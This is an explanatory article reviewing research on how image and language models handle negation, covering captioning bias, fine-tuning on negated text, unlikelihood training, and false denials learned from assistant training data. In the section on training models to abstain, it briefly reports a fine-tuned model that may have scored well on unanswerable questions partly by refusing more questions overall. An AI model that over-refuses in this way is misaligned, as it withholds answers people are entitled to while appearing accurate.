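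Models with more negation in their training data scored higher, but this is only a correlation across three families of models. Unlike OpenCLIP, LLaVA and Molmo also contain full language models, which were trained on ordinary text before any captions. Some models from 2024 did better still, such as OpenAI's o1 at 64.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 49.0%, while GPT-4o scored only 22.2%. Their developers may have added negated captions, but they have not disclosed the training data.

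### More captions of the same kind

Kamath and colleagues also compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes trained on between 80 million and two billion captions. With more computation, the error rate for recognising objects fell steeply, but the error rate on the negation test stayed at about 87%. If this trend continued, reaching human performance would take an impossible amount of computation, though the researchers accept that the trend might not hold at much larger scales. Adding captions translated from other languages raised one small model's score from 11.5% to 15.5%, which is still below chance.

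For colour, by contrast, very large text models overcame some reporting bias. Kamath and colleagues suggest that colour is easier because black shoes and a black horse share a visible feature. A model can therefore learn "black" from common examples and apply it to rare ones. Things that are "not black" have no such feature in common.

Going from 80 million captions to two billion should also give a model about 25 times as many negated captions, if their share stays the same. The increase barely helped, which suggests that the number of negations isn't the only problem. Their share may matter more, or the training method may do little to make the model use them. To match a photo with "a dog on a beach, not on a lead", a model usually needs only the dog and the beach, because no other caption in the batch mentions both. Kamath and colleagues make a similar point in an appendix.

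### Asking people to mention absences

To find out why captions lack negations, the researchers paid people to describe 100 photos under four sets of instructions. Only 2% of the captions contained a true negation under the instructions for COCO, a standard collection of captioned photos, and 3% did under LLaVA's. The share was 12% under the instructions for PixMo, part of Molmo's training data, and 52% when the instructions asked for negations, along with counts, positions, and what happened before or after.

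Longer captions didn't have the same effect. When the researchers used COCO's instructions but required at least 50 words, none of 50 captions contained a negation. So people can describe absences but seldom do unless asked. This is good causal evidence for the first step in the argument, at least for captions. Language models also tend to leave out absences. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA's training text, and few of its descriptions mention absences, so developers who generate training data would also have to ask for them.

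The study provides weaker evidence on whether training on more negations would help, because Kamath and colleagues didn't test this directly. They lacked the resources to collect enough captions with negations, so they tested counting instead. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 13B on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its accuracy on a counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy rose only to 50.7% when they used the same number of examples but 6.9% involved counting.

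This shows that a larger share of counting examples improves counting, but the result may not carry over to negation. The counting examples came from an existing set of questions that require the model to produce the number, whereas a model can often match a caption to its image without using the word "not".

### Training image models on negated captions

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, ran the missing experiment on a large scale. They started with about 10 million captioned images and created new captions in three steps:

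1. A language model listed the objects in each caption, along with other objects that might plausibly be in such a scene but weren't.
2. An object detector checked the image for both kinds of object.
3. The language model rewrote the caption to mention something absent.

This produced about 30 million captions. A second set of about 40 million gave each image one correct caption and three similar but false ones. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on the first set, on both sets together, or on the original captions as a control.

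The table shows results on photos from COCO. The search columns give the share of queries that returned the right image among the first five results, with and without a phrase such as "there is no dog" in the query. In the last column, the model had to pick the true caption from four.

| Extra training | Ordinary search | Search with negation | Choosing a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
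| Original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Negated captions and choices between captions | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Training on negated captions improved search with negation by 9.8 percentage points, but training on the original captions alone, as a control, improved it by 6.5. A better measure is how much worse a model does when the query contains a negation. That gap was 6.8 points before the extra training, 4.3 after training on the original captions and 0.7 after training on the negated ones. When the task was to choose a caption, training on the original captions made the model worse and training on the negated ones made it better. So adding negations to the training data improves how this kind of model handles them.

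The second set further raised the score for choosing captions, but it also gave the model practice at the same kind of task as the test. With this set, the score for ordinary search was 4.6 points below the result for the original captions. The same language model also rephrased many of the test captions, so the gains might be smaller on captions that people write.

Variety in the training captions matters too. *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (2024) describes an earlier CLIP model trained on negated captions and distracting images. Alhamoud and colleagues found that it gave nearly the same vector to every negated caption, whatever the caption denied. It could detect a negation but couldn't distinguish "no cats" from "no flowers". The researchers attribute this to its training captions, which all followed one template.

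Researchers disagree about the side effects. *Not Just What's There* argues that fine-tuning CLIP on negated captions overwrites some of what it learned before and transfers poorly to other kinds of images. *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that training only CLIP's text encoder improved its handling of negation without reducing general performance. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) reports the same after adapting only the encoder's first layers. The damage therefore seems to depend on how the model is fine-tuned.

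An image model can detect from the photo that there is no dog. These experiments therefore improve how it connects words such as "no" with what is in an image, without requiring it to remember that anything is absent. A text model has no photo to check when it answers a question about a village pool.

### Making the denied word less likely

For text models, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues changed both the training text and the training objective in *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021). They automatically negated sentences from Wikipedia and trained BERT on pairs such as "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___." If the first sentence is true, filling the blank with "soul" makes the second one false.

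Instead of making a word more probable, as ordinary training does, the unlikelihood objective lowers the probability of a word that the model should avoid. If *u* is that word and *x* is the pair of sentences, the training procedure minimises

loss = −log(1 − *p*(*u* | *x*)).

The loss is about 2.3 if BERT gives "soul" a probability of 0.9, but only about 0.1 if the probability is 0.1, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. A second objective kept BERT's predictions close to its original ones on sentences without an added negation, so that it would still predict that people have souls.

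The researchers tested the model on Kassner and Schütze's negated facts. The table shows how often the model's first choice for the blank was the word that the negation ruled out. The researchers trained the control with the second objective but not the unlikelihood objective.

| Source of the facts | BERT | Control | With unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia) | 8.6% | 5.0% | 2.1% |
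| ConceptNet (everyday facts) | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| T-REx (facts from Wikidata) | 21.4% | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| Google-RE (births and deaths) | 3.8% | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Average | 9.0% | 8.0% | 3.9% |

Accuracy on the original, positive facts hardly changed. Much of the improvement on the first two sources also appeared in the control, but the improvement on the other two came from the unlikelihood objective. That improvement disappeared when the researchers left out the first sentence of each pair. Without that sentence, nothing indicates whether a sentence such as "He did not advocate improvements" is false, so the training lowers the probability of words that might be correct.

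The method was less successful elsewhere. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on negated examples rose from 65.5% to 74.5% for the task with the least training data, but by less than two points for the two tasks with the most. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that the later training on those two tasks made the model forget what it had learned. With the larger version of BERT, the original settings didn't help, and stronger training reduced errors on negated facts only by making the model worse at positive ones.

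The model also learned very little about the world. Before the training, BERT completed "Charles Nodier did not die in" with "Paris", where he did die. Afterwards, its first choice was "vain", which makes sense but doesn't name a place where Nodier didn't die. Like the later method of Yoon and colleagues for questions, this method teaches a model to avoid one word after "not" without adding any facts about what is absent.

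### Pretraining on more negation

Another approach is to give a model more text in which negation matters. In *Improving negation detection with negation-focused pre-training*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2022) collected about 1.4 million sentences with negations. Half came from Wikipedia and half from descriptions of clinical trials, which list many conditions that patients must not have. They continued pretraining RoBERTa on these sentences and always hid the negation word, so the model had to predict it from the context.

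They then trained the model to find negation words and the parts of sentences those words apply to, known as their scope. On the kind of text it had been trained on, its scores rose by 1.3 points for finding the words and 1.6 for finding their scope. On other kinds of text, they rose by 3.3 and 1.7 points. About two thirds of the 3.3-point gain came from the extra sentences alone, without hiding the negation words. The model also got better at recognising that "not sure" in a vet's notes expresses doubt rather than an absence. A hospital could use such a model to find symptoms that its notes record as absent, but the model would miss any absence that nobody had recorded.

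Rezaei and Blanco ran the clearest test of a gap in pretraining. They suspected that BERT had never been trained on pairs of sentences in which a negation determines whether the second can follow the first, so they created such pairs from Wikipedia. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" can be followed by "It didn't display any images" but not by "It displayed some images". In one task, the model had to decide whether the second sentence was the real continuation or a version with the negation added or removed. In another, it was given only the first sentence and had to predict whether the next would contain a negation.

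The table shows the effect of the first task on two models.

| Test | BERT-base, before and after | RoBERTa-large, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CONDAQA, accuracy | 45.4% → 47.8% | 64.9% → 68.0% |
| CONDAQA, all four passages right | 3.4% → 3.6% | 29.6% → 34.0% |
| RTE with added negation | 52.7% → 74.5% | 84.7% → 87.2% |
| SNLI with added negation | 44.8% → 47.4% | 56.0% → 56.5% |
| MNLI with added negation | 63.5% → 65.0% | 69.9% → 69.9% |
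| Errors on negated Wikidata facts | 22.3% → 2.4% | 14.3% → 0.4% |
| Accuracy on positive Wikidata facts | 29.5% → 28.8% | 15.5% → 15.5% |

The largest improvement may not reflect the near-perfect understanding it suggests, because a model can avoid errors on negated facts by answering at random, as Rezaei and Blanco warn. The passages in CONDAQA are a better test, and the gains there are smaller and uneven. RoBERTa-base improved most, but it still got all four passages right only 17.6% of the time, up from 2.4%. Adding negations to some sentences and removing them from others worked better than doing only one. Similarly, Vicuna needed both affirmative and negated sentences in García-Ferrero and colleagues' experiment.

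These results support the idea that models get too little practice with negation from pretraining text. The evidence would be stronger if the comparison models had received the same amount of further training on ordinary sentences. RoBERTa-base also improved from 44.1% to 59.6% on passages where an editor had removed the negation, so some of the gain may come from practice at comparing sentences in general.

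Training RoBERTa-large on both tasks at once also reduced its accuracy on positive Wikidata facts from 15.5% to 3.7%. The model still made almost no errors on the negated versions, so a model can do well on that test even if it gets few of the positive facts right.

### Denials about particular people and things

None of these experiments adds statements like "The town has no pool" and then asks about other towns. One in *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The paper studies Tülu 3, an open assistant whose developers published all of its training data. About 250 of the roughly 940,000 example conversations in that data reject a false claim about an invention. For instance, when a user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, the reply begins "James Watt did not invent the airplane".

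The denials transferred to new names, but also to true claims. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the finished model wrongly replied that he hadn't. It seems to have learned to answer questions of the form "When did X invent Y?" with a denial. To check that the examples were the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of them. Removing the examples reduced false denials, and so did adding examples that answered similar questions about real inventions. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

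This experiment changed only the example conversations from the first stage of assistant training, and didn't repeat the reinforcement learning that follows. But the researchers found similar behaviour in commercial models. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5+8=13. Since it gave the right sum, a lack of knowledge can't explain the error. The model's training data isn't public, so nobody outside Anthropic can trace the cause.

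A medical experiment had a more extreme result. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on cancer questions with false premises. Training raised the share of such questions that the model clearly corrected from 1% to 62%. But the model also wrongly "corrected" every cancer question with a true premise, whereas it had corrected none of these before training. Its training examples with true premises came from a different dataset, so it could do well in training by correcting anything about cancer.

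Adding true denials to the training data can make a model less accurate if the examples have something else in common. For example, if every added sentence about a pool said that there wasn't one, the model might learn to deny that any place has a pool.

### Training models to abstain

Developers can also train a model to abstain when it lacks the facts, which doesn't require them to know what is absent. To generate examples for a product support assistant, *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) took 100 questions about a user manual, replaced the relevant passage for each with a random one, and had a language model write a reply saying that the passage didn't cover the subject. Such examples teach a model to say that a document doesn't mention a feature without claiming that the feature doesn't exist.

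Training a model to abstain carries over to new cases better for some kinds of error than for others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compared two kinds of invented answer. The first kind produced similar activations from case to case, and training on examples led a LLaMA model to refuse 82% of new cases. The second kind produced more varied activations, and the training carried over poorly. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested several fine-tuned models on answerable and unanswerable questions, including questions about invented concepts. The model that caught the most unanswerable questions also refused most often overall, so some of its success may have come from refusing more of everything.

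### A test with pools

A direct test of reporting bias would need places, such as villages and resort hotels, whose facilities are listed in official registers. For half of these places, researchers could add sentences to a model's training text saying whether the place has a pool, with presence and absence stated as often as each occurs. A control model would get the same number of sentences about the same places, but on another subject. The researchers would then ask both models about the other half, using yes-or-no questions, questions such as "When does the pool open?" and requests for a description.

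If the model improved only on the places in the added text, it would have memorised individual facts. If it invented fewer pools in other villages but still recognised those at resort hotels, it would have learned something about where pools are usually absent, as the argument from reporting bias predicts. If it also began to answer that the hotels had no pools, it would have learned a general tendency to answer no. Testing only villages couldn't separate the last two outcomes, because if 2% of villages had a pool, a model that always answered no would be right 98% of the time.
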